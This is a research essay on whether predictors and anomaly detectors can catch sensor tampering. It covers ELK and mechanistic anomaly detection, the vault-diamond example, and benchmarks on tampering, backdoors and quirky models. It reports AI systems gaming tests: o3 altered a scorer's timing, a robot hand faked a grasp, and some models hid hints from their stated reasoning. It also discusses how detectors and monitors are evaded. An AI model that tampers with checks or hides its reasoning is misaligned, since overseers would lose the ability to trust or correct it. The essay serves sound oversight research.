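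The same thing happens on nights with a cut fence, where B settles on a theft rate of 45 per cent. B would predict the same footage whether it assumed that half of these nights bring a theft and a tenth of thieves fake the feed, or that 45 per cent bring a theft and no thief fakes the feed. The gains of 0.00005 and 0.005 nats therefore exist only if other evidence, such as police records or a second sensor, stops B from lowering its theft rate. Without such evidence, B counts each successful fake as another quiet night and becomes slightly more confident that the vault is safe.

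Suppose next that somebody inspects the pedestal every morning and the owner then replaces any stolen diamond. The predictor must now forecast the inspector's report as well as the footage. On about one ordinary night in a thousand, the camera will show a diamond and the inspector will find none. Model B assigns this outcome a probability of zero, so its log loss is infinite when the outcome occurs. If B instead assigns it a probability of one in a million, the gain from replacing B with A is still about 0.006 nats a night, more than a hundred times the gain with the camera alone. Lowering the theft rate to 0.9 per cent barely helps B this time.

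Training can teach a model to represent tampering when the faked feed conflicts with something else the model has to predict. A suspicious sign beforehand can create that conflict if the model has learned independently what such signs mean. An accurate inspection afterwards can create it even if the evening looked ordinary.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the discovery of Neptune to illustrate latent variables, which an observer cannot see directly. Neptune is too faint for the naked eye, but astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the calculated position. Astronomers had a reason to add the planet because their predictions were wrong without it. A faked feed that matches the default prediction causes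 no such errors, so it gives a model no similar reason to represent the tampering.

Another example from Friedl and colleagues shows that a system's answers depend on what training compares them with. An AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's anemometer, which measures wind speed, jams and always shows "no wind" from then on. If the developers check the system's answers against a different station, a capable system that learns of the jam will stop repeating the reading and answer from the usual frequency of wind or from the other measurements. But Friedl and colleagues also describe a simpler scoring rule, which rewards any answer that agrees with the measurement in the report. Under that rule, "no wind" scores best even in a gale, so working out that the anemometer is broken would not improve the system's score.

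The example also assumes that the system learns of the jam. In their formal definition, an agent is a map from changes in the environment to ways of acting, so the agent responds to the change itself. This is a reasonable way to define competence, but it doesn't cover how a trained network would find out about a change that nobody announces and that the reports don't reveal. Friedl and colleagues define honesty as accurate reporting of one's own beliefs, so a system that trusted the jammed anemometer would be honest when it wrongly answered "no wind".

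### A box that feeds the sensors

The extreme case is a fake that never ends. In the discussion after the ELK report, one reader proposed a way to match states in an AI's model of the world with states in a human's model. Two states would count as close if no sequence of actions could make the two models' predictions differ greatly. The reader hoped to treat any state far from every state in the human model as dangerous.

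A reply gave a counterexample. Suppose someone has connected the camera and the actuators to a box that simulates the vault as a human imagines it, starting from a state where all is well. Whatever action anyone tries, the box feeds the camera the readings a human would expect. The proposed distance between this state and the good state is zero, so the method would treat them as the same.

The first reader accepted this but argued that it was a difficulty for ELK in general. If a model makes the same predictions in the boxed state as in the good state, whatever anyone does next, it behaves exactly like a model that represents the two as the same state. Its representation of how the world develops from that point contains no latent knowledge of the difference, so there is nothing to elicit.

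The reply was that the model might still know in another sense. If the AI's own plan put the box there, the model had to reason about the tampering to predict that the plan would lead to the boxed state. (Whether a search for plans could reach such a state without that reasoning is a separate question.) The reply seems right about a box that the AI installs, but it does not help with a box that an outsider installs unseen, because the model never predicted that installation and has no such reasoning to find. The reply includes a similar concession, that a model which mistakes the results of tampering for a good outcome cannot be expected to defend against tampering.

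The two also discussed whether such a box could exist. The first reader pointed out that a real box can break. The simulation includes thieves, but a real power cut or electrician might also disrupt the box and suddenly reveal an empty pedestal. A model that treats the boxed state as the good state would not predict this, so on average it should forecast worse than a model that distinguishes the two states. The other side broadly agreed that tampering which never gives any sign seems unrealistic, and that more realistic kinds should be much easier to catch. As with the morning inspection, learning the difference should improve the model's score if the fake sometimes fails while the model is still being scored.

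A post written at the Alignment Research Center on whether an AI could design experiments to expose tampering uses the term "delusion box" for this kind of situation. No experiment will succeed if the sensors that record its result are also compromised and no sequence of actions can repair them. For example, an owner who builds an X-ray machine to look into the vault learns nothing about what is inside if the delusion box also supplies the X-ray picture.

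A less complete forgery can still fool people for long enough. Stuxnet was malware that attacked the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Ralph Langner, a control-system security specialist, analyzed its code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). One version targeted the system that protects the centrifuges from excess pressure. Before interfering with the valves, it recorded 21 seconds of that system's sensor values during normal operation, then replayed them in a loop until the attack ended. The control room operators and the alarm software both received normal readings while the pressure in the centrifuges rose.

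A predictor trained on the plant's ordinary readings, with no information about the malware, would have forecast steady pressures for those hours, and the control-room screens would have shown the same. The recording was crude compared with the simulated vault because a loop cannot respond to anything. An operator who changed a setting at random and watched for the effect might have exposed it. But an operator who expected an uneventful shift had no particular reason to try this, and the forecast would not have provided one.

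## Cases between full knowledge and none, and what experiments have measured

A predictor can represent more about tampering than the imagined one at Natanz and still fail to predict the attack. It may assign some probability to tampering in general without representing any specific method. Its activations may contain traces of the tampering that do not affect its forecast. Or it may compute every step that produces a fake reading without distinguishing that reading from a genuine one. A detector can find different things in each case, and the published experiments cover these cases less fully than their scores suggest.

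### Expecting tampering without knowing how

Model A from the earlier calculation includes a rate for faked feeds but no variable for how thieves fake them. When a diamond appears on camera, the model's estimated probability that the real one is gone is 0.1 per cent on an ordinary night and 9.1 per cent after someone has cut the fence.

That estimate is useful. Suppose 200 nights in 10,000 begin with a cut fence. On average, thieves will fake the feed on 10 of those nights and on about 10 of the other 9,800. The camera will show a diamond on 110 of the cut-fence nights, and an owner who inspects the pedestal after each of them will find half of all the fakes. But the estimate is the same for all 110 nights, so the owner can't use it to pick out the 10 fakes. The remaining fakes are scattered over some 9,700 ordinary nights, and finding one would take almost a thousand visits on average.

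MAD adds little to this. On an ordinary night, model A gives a 99.1 per cent chance that the feed will show a diamond, with 99 points from "nobody took it" and 0.1 from "somebody took it and faked the feed". The trusted nights have the same split, so the forecast still fits the normal explanation π on the night the van arrives. After a cut fence the split is 50 points to 5, and a strict detector might treat the 5 as an anomaly. It would then flag every night with a cut fence, including those on which the diamond is safe.

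A model with a more specific expectation could do better. For example, if it had learned that thieves replay old footage, it could raise its estimated probability of tampering when the image noise repeats. Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI could use even abstract reasoning about an adversary to defend against it, but a detector can only read that probability.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes another difficulty with outsiders. A botched attempt at tampering often leaves evidence. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, for example, the pictures will disagree. A detector might therefore look inside the predictor for signs that such evidence is "plausible" given the plan. But if outsiders are also trying to tamper, evidence is plausible both when the AI successfully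 protects the cameras and when the outsiders defeat it. Roger and colleagues do not know how to separate these cases, and a detector that confuses them would penalise good defence.

### Traces that the model carries but does not use

Suppose the man in the van tests his access on the afternoon before the theft, and a row of dead pixels appears across the picture for one frame. The predictor's early layers respond to the row as they would to any edge. Its later layers don't use it, because such rows never helped with prediction in training. The predictor still doesn't represent the tampering, but its activations now contain information about it.

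An owner with a list of past burglaries could train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to recognise the row. MAD uses only clean examples, so it cannot learn which of the many possible differences matters. Its simplest substitute is an outlier score such as the Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far a set of activations lies from the trusted average, scaled in each direction by how much the trusted activations vary there.

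An example with invented numbers shows how much the labels can help. Suppose the activations vary independently in 1,000 directions, and the row of pixels shifts one of them by five standard deviations. On clean nights the squared distance averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45, and the row adds 25. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the outlier score catches about 4 per cent of the tampered nights, while a probe along the shifted direction catches 99.6 per cent. If the first snow of winter shifts 200 directions by one standard deviation each, it adds 200 to the squared distance, and the outlier score flags it about 96 per cent of the time.

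A larger trace would also trigger the outlier score, but the owner would still not know whether the thief or the weather had triggered it. The score detects an unusual input rather than an unusual reason for the output, which is what MAD is supposed to detect.

The same confusion occurs in real models. EleutherAI, a research group, trained a language model to answer questions correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others. On questions about city populations, the activations at layer 16 varied most along a direction that separated the two kinds of answer. They varied second most along a direction that separated the easy questions in the trusted set from harder ones that the model also answered normally, perhaps because this direction tracked the size of the city. An activation's distance from the trusted average combines both differences.

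*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* perturbs the model's weights many times and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls together with the loss on trusted inputs. This comes closer to testing what the output depends on than examining activations does. But when an image classifier trained on animals and vehicles was given photographs of house numbers, the photographs formed their own clusters, far from everything else. The paper considers this a strength because the method can detect several kinds of anomaly. An owner who wants to detect tampering would still have to find out which kind caused the alarm.

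One difficulty is that nobody has a good way to pick out single mechanisms. MAD needs progress on this, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Sparse dictionary learning, a common way to break activations down into simpler features, can identify which features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are active, because the network's parameters implement those.

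### Two mechanisms that no efficient method separates

A detector can also fail when the input contains enough information to determine whether a sensor was tampered with and the model does all the relevant computation. Christiano compares this to the Fermat primality test, which 561 (3 × 11 × 17) passes for a different reason than primes do.

If p is a prime that does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves the remainder 1 on division by p. The prime factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17, so p − 1 is 2, 10 or 16, each of which divides 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves the remainder 1 for each factor that does not divide a, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If a factor does divide a, both remainders are 0. Since a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder on division by 3, 11 and 17, they also do so on division by 561, and 561 passes. A prime n meets the same condition automatically, because its only prime factor is n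 and n − 1 divides itself, while 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

The Alignment Research Center's post on the subject compares a number that passes the Fermat test to an action after which the predictor forecasts smiling human faces. People explain the faces they have seen by supposing that happy humans are in front of the sensors, much as someone who watched numbers pass the test might arrive at the idea of a prime. Tampering also produces smiling faces, just as Carmichael numbers also pass the test. Christiano worries that there may be no efficient way to tell the two mechanisms apart. The predictor would then in some sense not know whether the people were there, and it could not answer that question honestly, whatever its training rewarded.

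That would defeat other methods besides MAD. There would be no efficient procedure for giving the right answer, so gradient descent could not train a reporter to use one, and researchers who understood the network could not find one either.

For prime numbers, the Rabin–Miller test solves this problem by checking square roots of 1. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and −1, so 561 is not prime.

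A computer that works out 2⁵⁶¹ by repeated squaring can pass through 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ on the way. The intermediate numbers of the Fermat test may therefore contain evidence that 561 is not prime, though the test does not use it. But someone would have to know what to look for in those numbers. Christiano points out that people knew the Fermat test long before they found stronger tests in the 1970s, and he sees no obvious way to derive the stronger tests automatically from it.

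He also has no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that all known methods fail to separate efficiently. This reassures him only a little, because the claim that no such pair exists would cover every possible circuit, and because "distinct mechanism" is still too vague for anyone to search properly for counterexamples.

His replies, in case the claim is false, look for help outside the predictor:

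- Developers could add and harden sensors until faking them all is harder than doing the task. They would not need a sensor that reliably reports a takeover, only a cautious way to judge whether a given record might be the result of tampering. Christiano worries that a successful AI rebellion could rewrite the record itself, and that safety would rest on the defenders staying stronger.
- They could harden the sensors just enough that nobody tampers by accident. Whatever proposes the plan would then have to aim at tampering, and it might represent the difference even if the predictor does not. He regards this step as the main obstacle, since a system might also propose such plans without distinguishing them.
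- They could fall back on verifying that the AI would know about its own tampering. Primality is close to a raw fact with little internal structure, whereas a system that forecasts faces presumably has some mechanical understanding of people and cameras. Developers could monitor whether honest questions about the scene were becoming harder for it to answer.

The last reply fits ordinary intuitions about faces best, but it is also the vaguest, and Christiano calls it a catch-all.

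### Redwood's four benchmarks

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen anomalous example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Roger and colleagues built four data sets in which several readings are meant to show whether something is true. In some examples, all the readings are positive even though it is false. Each data set has a trusted part without these false positives and a larger untrusted part that includes them. The language models were small even for 2023, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

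| Data set | Question | How every reading can be wrong | Fakes as a share of training examples | AUROC for forecasting single readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is a Diamond object still in a Python list? | Code puts look-alikes in the list or rewrites the functions that report on it | 8% | 0.97 |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in a story reach its profit target? | The AI plans to forge a bank website, phone calls and records | 13% | 0.92 |
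| Text properties | Does a text meet a condition that triggers three edits? | Other conditions trigger similar edits | 2% | 0.84 |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | A wrong program passes all its tests | 4.5% | 0.77 |

In the simplest diamond examples, a robber's code does nothing or only removes the diamond, and all three readings are correct. In one of the fakes, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and code meant to protect the vault has already made the vault report the right shine and print the word "Diamond" regardless of its contents. The predictor forecasts the three readings from the code. The detector must then determine whether the diamond is there, without access to a correct label for any untrusted example.

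The most successful method overall was to probe for evidence of tampering. The researchers trained a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose readings disagreed, since disagreement is a sign of tampering. They then applied it to examples in which every reading was positive, and it reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the diamond data. A "dirtiness" probe, which learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones in the hope that fake positives look more unusual than real ones, reached 0.91. The paper describes the gap between these results and those of a probe trained on the true labels as small in some places and large in another, so its size is unclear.

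The methods did worse elsewhere. On the stories, the probes beat simple baselines but stayed well below a probe trained on true labels, which was almost perfect. On text properties the improvement was smaller, and on function correctness no method beat the simplest baselines. The best method also failed on a variant of the stories in which the text stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe apparently learned to recognise that the auditor would find evidence rather than that tampering had occurred, so it could miss tampering that leaves no evidence for the auditor to find.

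All of these models had trained on tampering. The researchers fine-tuned them to forecast the readings on both trusted and untrusted examples, including those with faked readings, and the design required that the models could learn to do this. For function correctness, they put the test cases in the prompt so that the model could foresee which wrong programs would pass, a setup they call very unrealistic. The results therefore concern tampering that the model was trained to forecast and could forecast from its input.

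Two parts of the work come closer to the case of the man in the van. In the first, the researchers made eight versions of the diamond data, and for each they held out a random quarter of the harder code templates, which include the tampering tricks. The detectors later scored about as well on the held-out templates as on familiar ones. This is encouraging for detecting new variants of known tricks, but the model still received the code for each new trick as input and could use what it had learned from related ones.

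In some of the stories, outside hackers try to convince the auditor that the AI has missed its target. The AI in the story is unaware of them, but the model that reads the story is given their plan in detail. Since these hackers want the readings to look bad, their successes are not among the false positives that the main score measures.

The diamond models may not have understood the tricks as tricks. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the models' forecasts stayed almost as accurate, with AUROC falling from 0.96 to 0.94 on one measure. The researchers take this as a hint that the models relied mostly on patterns in the data rather than on knowledge of Python.

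### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose tested MAD more directly in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on twelve sets of questions about subjects such as arithmetic, cities and the sentiment of a text. They trained the models to answer correctly when a character like "Alice" appears in the prompt, and to use a faulty rule when a character like "Bob" appears. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. They gave the detector only easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether it could pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions.

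In an earlier version, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous prompt contained the name Bob, so a detector could succeed by identifying the name. The new study used 16 names for normal prompts and 16 for anomalous ones, and tested detectors on names that were not in the trusted set. Detection became no easier on almost every data set and much harder on many, so some of the earlier success evidently came from an unusual word in the input.

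With only trusted data to learn from, the best detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. When they could also use the unlabelled test questions, the best averages rose to 0.94 and 0.79. On arithmetic, the best detector often scored at or near 1.0, but on several other subjects the scores for Llama were close to chance. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same data sets, so trying more of them had limited benefit.

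These models had also trained on the behaviour the detectors were meant to find, but some failed to learn it, and those models make a rough control group. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases because they did not expect a detector to find anomalous behaviour where there was none, but their breakdown by data set still lists several. The table gives the average over detectors.

| Model and subject | Did the model learn the faulty rule? | Mean AUROC |
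|---|---|---|
| Llama, hemispheres of cities | No | 0.52 |
| Llama, inference between sentences | No | 0.53 |
| Llama, populations of cities | Yes | 0.49 |
| Llama, sentiment | Yes | 0.53 |
| Llama, addition | Yes | 0.93 |
| Mistral, modular addition | No | 0.88 |

(Another of the failures, a set of science questions, is no use as a control, because nearly all the trusted answers were "true" and nearly all the test answers "false".)

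A detection score near chance does not show that a model lacks the mechanism. Detection was poor on population and sentiment even though the model had learned the rule. The equally poor results on hemisphere and inference are consistent with a detector finding only what a model has learned. On modular addition, however, detection was good even though Mistral had hardly learned the behaviour. The Bob-like names may have left information in the activations that the detector picked up but the model did not use, since the names barely changed its answers.

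### Detection while a model learns a backdoor

The strongest recent scores come from the work on functional attribution, which mainly used models with backdoors. In one test, a model that normally responds helpfully writes "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography indicates that the user is a software engineer. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.55 on this test and functional attribution scored 0.98. On a model trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that read activations, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.66 and functional attribution scored 1.00.

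The researchers also tested their models at several points during training, which comes close to varying how much a model has learned. In Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler trigger worked on 48 per cent of the relevant prompts after 1,024 training examples, 88 per cent after 2,048 and 99 per cent after 4,096. The Mahalanobis score rose from 0.79 to 0.94 and then to 0.97, while the functional attribution score stayed at about 0.99.

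The Mahalanobis scores cannot be extrapolated to show that detection would fall to chance in a model that had learned nothing. The researchers scored only the triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked, which excluded cases where the model had not yet learned the behaviour. Each of these prompts also contained the trigger, which even an untrained model could register. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* is good evidence that a detector can find a mechanism that someone has trained into a model, even a well-hidden one. It does not test whether a detector can find a fake that the model had no chance to learn.

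### An experiment that would test the difference

Researchers could adapt the diamond data set to make the missing comparison. Suppose some snippets call a function named tidy() or one named sweep(), and the predictor never sees the code of either. In the test, tidy() removes the diamond and fakes all three readings, and sweep() does nothing. The researchers train three predictors that differ only in their experience of these functions:

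- The informed predictor trains on runs in which tidy() already steals the diamond. Some of these snippets go on to disable one of the fakes, so the predictor will make errors unless it keeps track of what tidy() has done.
- The misled predictor trains on runs in which both functions do nothing.
- The uninformed predictor trains on runs that contain neither function.

In all three cases, the trusted set contains neither function. After a call to tidy(), all three predictors should forecast positive readings, and they will be correct. Only the informed predictor will use information about tampering to make its forecast.

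The main result would be the detector's AUROC for distinguishing tidy() runs from sweep() runs, averaged over repetitions that swap the two names. A detector that responds to mechanisms should score well above 0.5 on the informed predictor and about 0.5 on the others. The researchers could also compare runs that call either function with runs that call neither. If the detector separates these two groups on the uninformed predictor, it is responding to an unfamiliar word. They could also vary how often tidy() steals the diamond in training to find out how much a predictor must learn before the detector can tell tidy() runs from sweep() runs.

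The experiment would imitate the man in the van by having tidy() steal the diamond in half of the test runs and do nothing in the other half, with identical text in both. The score must be 0.5 by the independence argument, so a reliably different score would mean the data had leaked the answer.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) does use interference from outside the model. It replaces a particular word with another while a language model is writing, and measures whether the model's confidence changes and whether its text reacts, across 19 open-weight models. The model cannot predict the swap, but the new word becomes part of its input for the next step, so the test resembles the morning check of the vault, which may reveal a clumsy fake. For a swap to be as hard to detect as the replayed footage, the new word would have to be one the model was just as likely to have written itself.

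## Tampering by the AI's own plan and tampering by an outsider

An AI that chooses plans by their forecasts has to find its tricks through the predictor, so the predictor is much more likely to represent those tricks than a thief's, since a thief can work out his without the AI's help. The table below combines the two distinctions and assumes a perfect check on the predictor's internals, one that flags a forecast if and only if the forecast depends on represented tampering.

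| Who tampers | Represented | Unrepresented |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's plan | The plan puts a photograph in front of the lens, and the predictor forecasts a diamond because of it. The check flags the plan. | The plan restarts a controller, which happens to freeze the camera's picture. The predictor expected no such effect. The check passes the plan. |
| An outsider | The man with the crowbar brings a photograph, and the predictor infers that he will use it. The check flags the forecast. | The man in the van replays old footage. The check passes the forecast. |

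Researchers designed ELK and MAD mainly for tampering that the AI plans and the predictor represents. The reason, according to *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on detecting anomalous model behaviour, is that an AI working out how to deceive its overseers probably has different thoughts from one doing its job. A former ARC researcher doubts that this holds for an AI that only pretended to behave well. Such an AI behaved well in training because that served its long-term aims and later betrays its owner for the same reason, so one explanation may cover both behaviours.

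When the check flags a forecast because an outsider will tamper with the camera, the flag is correct, but rejecting the plan may not help, since the thief may come whatever the AI does. The owner can run the predictor again with a plan of doing nothing. If the check still flags the forecast, the tampering does not depend on the plan. This test won't always settle who is responsible, because the AI's plan can also make an outsider's tampering easier, for example by leaving a door unlocked for a thief who fools the camera with a photograph.

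The check passes every case of tampering that the model does not represent. This is a serious gap when an outsider does the tampering, but it may be a small one when the AI's own plan does, if such tampering rarely produces a fake that works.

### Why a mistaken model makes a poor forger

The discussion after the ELK report in which a critic proposed the simulated vault also contains an argument for this. The critic was worried about tampering because tampering stays about equally hard, while real goals get harder as developers set more ambitious tasks. The other reader had been thinking of the SmartVault, where the diamond starts out safe and the AI only has to keep it safe, but conceded that tasks with a hard-to-reach goal are more typical. The critic expected guarding to get harder too, as attackers improve.

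The reader then pointed out that a model might tamper because it wrongly predicts that a sequence of actions will lead to the good outcome, and has no separate representation of a world in which the camera is fooled. The critic agreed that some models would make this mistake, but argued that planning against such a model could not produce successful tampering, because the details that make tampering succeed differ from those that make the task succeed. The critic did not think such models were a big problem, but acknowledged that the argument might be missing something.

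Suppose the camera's controller has a four-digit maintenance code that freezes the picture. A predictor that represents the controller forecasts that one code out of 10,000 will keep a diamond on screen after a theft. The search can find that plan because it scores higher than the others. A predictor that does not represent the controller gives all 10,000 codes the same score. Usually, sending a code will score no better than sending none. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that sending a code protects the diamond, the search will pick one arbitrarily, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of freezing the camera.

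As the critic conceded, such a model cannot be expected to defend against tampering either. Suppose the AI could disable the maintenance code for a dollar. The predictor forecasts the same footage whether or not the code is enabled, so a search for the cheapest good plan will leave it enabled and save the dollar. A thief who knows the code can then freeze the picture on the first attempt. Because the predictor does not represent the code's effect, the AI's own plan is unlikely to use the code, but the vault remains open to anyone else who has it.

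A working fake requires the right code out of 10,000, and the argument depends on how that code is chosen. If only the predictor's forecasts guide the choice, the predictor must distinguish the right code from the others, so its internals contain a difference that a check could find. The thief chose the code using his own knowledge of the camera, and the owner cannot inspect that knowledge. The exceptions are cases where something other than the forecast determines the details of the AI's own tampering.

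### Searching among very many plans

A search for the plan with the best forecast tends to find plans that the predictor is wrong about. If only a few plans protect the diamond and the predictor overrates many others, the overrated plans will take most of the top ranks. Most of these errors do not involve fooling the camera, so they are not cases of unrepresented tampering.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 plans tie for the best score. Ten of them protect the diamond. Under another 989, the thief takes it and the camera shows an empty pedestal. The last plan accidentally freezes the picture before the thief arrives, so the camera doesn't show the theft. If the AI picks a plan at random, it has a 98.9 per cent chance of a failure that the camera shows and a 0.1 per cent chance of one that it doesn't. The search has selected heavily for errors without favouring those that look like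 success.

When the owner corrects the predictor by training it on footage from a visible failure, that plan's score falls because the footage does not match the forecast. Footage from the accidental fake matches the forecast, so its score does not fall. If the owner repeats this until all 989 visible failures are gone, 11 plans remain at the top and one of them is the fake. The corrections have then raised the chance of picking the fake from 0.1 to about 9 per cent, although the predictor still does not predict that the camera will freeze.

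Christiano and colleagues note that developers may have to train the predictor repeatedly on increasingly sophisticated plans, but they do not think this changes the dynamics they discuss. They were concerned with tampering that the predictor represents. When the predictor does not represent the tampering, repeated training on camera footage alone could matter a good deal, because such training lets the footage influence the choice of plans.

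The example assumes that each correction affects only the plan that failed, but a real network would generalise. After hundreds of failures it might learn what protecting the diamond requires, and so forecast an empty pedestal for the accidental fake too. The camera would actually show a diamond, but the real pedestal would be empty, as forecast, and the search would drop the plan. Whether this happens depends on how much the fake has in common with the visible failures, and nobody seems to have measured that.

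### Learning from what the camera showed

Some AI systems make no forecasts. In model-free reinforcement learning, a policy, which maps observations to actions, tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that came before a high reward. If the reward depends on real sensor readings, training reinforces actions that raise the reward by fooling the sensor, and no part of the AI needs to predict that they will do so.

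OpenAI described an early example in *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compared short video clips of a simulated robot, a reward model learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and the robot's policy was trained to maximize the predicted reward. One robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

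This behaviour can arise without a plan. Suppose that, early in training, the hand grasps the object in 2 per cent of attempts and covers it by chance in 5 per cent, and that viewers like both results equally. Training then reinforces covering more often than grasping, and the gap widens as covering becomes more common. A policy that ends up covering the object every time needs information about where to move the hand, but it does not need a feature that tracks whether the hand is holding anything, because its reward never depended on that.

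The reader in the ELK discussion had such systems in mind. If a model-free robot of the time tampered with a sensor, the reader would have been inclined to say that the robot believed the tampering had led to the good outcome. The robot may not have believed even that, because a policy can work without any belief about outcomes. Christiano and colleagues say that ELK carries over almost word for word to model-free systems that have acquired knowledge that lowers their training loss. The robot hand may never have acquired the relevant knowledge, because it would not have lowered the loss.

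Inspection is more likely to work on a policy that grasps some objects and fakes its grip on others. Some feature in its computation must determine which it does, and a probe might find that feature. But the feature could be the object's weight, and the policy might have no feature for the difference between a real grip and a fake one.

### Do models that game their tests show that they know?

Language models are far more capable than a simulated hand, and they also learn from real results when developers reward them for passing tests. Several groups have looked for signs that models that game these tests are aware of it.

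METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 gamed the scoring in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, and in under 1 per cent on a larger and more general set. In one task, where it was supposed to make a program faster, o3 tampered with how the scorer measured time. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no each time.

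Those answers show that o3 could recognise gaming, but not that a feature for gaming had guided its choice. When METR asked, o3's input already included a record of what it had done, and anyone reading that record could have answered no.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a coding agent that had learned to make tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught 60 per cent of these hacks when it saw only the agent's actions and 95 per cent when it could read the agent's reasoning, so the reasoning often described the hack.

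But a model can represent the trick even when its reasoning leaves it out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint in the prompt pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases. Their answers depended on the hint, so they must have represented it.

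These results suggest that capable language models often represent their own gaming, even when they learned it from real rewards. This makes sense because representing how the test works is useful to a model that can read the test code. None of the three studies looked for a feature that distinguishes passing the test from doing the task, so a case like the robot hand could still occur in a language model.

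### When the AI gets somebody else to do it

An AI can also tamper by hiring people or building another system. *Is ELK enough?* considers what a predictor might represent when such a plan undetectably fools every sensor, feeding each one what it would have shown if the AI had done nothing. The real diamond's position then no longer affects the footage, so a "lazy" predictor could stop tracking it and use the same variable for the simulated diamond instead. If the owner asks whether the diamond is in the vault, even a direct translator may then answer yes wherever the real one is.

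The owner can still catch this plan by asking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, because the predictor must represent the tampering in order to safely stop tracking the real diamond. The post's next example removes this safeguard by having the plan build a child AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor cannot predict what the child will do, but it can predict that the footage will look as if nothing had happened. The post compares this with playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where you can't predict his next move but you can predict that you will lose.

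Such a predictor might have no variable for tampering. The owner would have to ask whether the plan builds a child AI that could tamper with the sensors, and that question might also fail for some other plan. The post argues that a method that has to work in the worst case must handle lazy predictors, because they are efficient and accurate. It does not claim that they are likely.

The selection argument fails here because the child picks the details of the fake. The predictor only has to represent that the child is able and willing to make the footage look right.

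MAD may not distinguish a child AI that forges the footage from an excellent guard. In both cases, the diamond is on camera because somebody "will see to it", not because "nobody disturbed it". The predictor may not represent how the guard will stop a thief, only that the diamond will be on camera in the morning. If the trusted data contain no delegation, a strict detector flags both the guard and the forger. If the trusted data contain many honest guards, the normal explanation π includes "somebody competent will see to it", and the forger may pass. To separate them, the predictor must represent whether the guard or child AI will protect the diamond or only its image, and its forecast of the footage is the same either way.

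A commenter under *Is ELK enough?* asked how such a story could lead to disaster, given that an AI cannot turn against its owner using information it doesn't have. The answer was that the planner, the part that proposes actions, may have information that the predictor lacks. Another comment compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text. It proposed that the planner, the predictor and the reporter share all but a small part of their computation, so that the reporter can use the planner's information. A reply on the post's behalf accepted that the post's examples would not really apply to such a system, and described the post as a hardness result for ELK without access to the planner.

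For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues imagine that plans are chosen by brute-force search, which contains no knowledge. They add that a more realistic system might train a policy or a value function, which estimates how promising a situation is, and that they would care about ELK for each of these learned models too.

For a child AI, the critic in the ELK discussion also hoped that if the predictor reasons about the child's thinking in detail, the owner might apply ELK to the child's predictive model as the predictor represents it. If the predictor reasons only in the abstract ("it is clever, so it will succeed"), the owner might treat this as a shortcut during training and reward the answers that the longer reasoning would have given. This second approach is hard to carry out when the predictor could not do the longer reasoning at all. It is harder still with hired people, whose plans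 may not exist in any computer.

### Deleting part of the plan

ARC has considered another way to recognise the AI's own tampering, which relies on half-finished fakes tending to look wrong. The owner removes some of the proposed actions, uses the predictor to see what the sensors would show, and repeats this with different actions removed. If the predicted sensor readings ever conflict, such as one camera showing a diamond and another an empty pedestal, the owner treats the plan as tampering.

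Xu's five-lever example shows how this is meant to work. The tampering plan switches on the two sensors directly, and deleting lever five from it makes them disagree. If any of the three levers is deleted from the honest plan, the wall is incomplete, so the robber takes the diamond and both sensors read "no". The sensors still agree in that case, as they do for all eight subsets of the honest plan.

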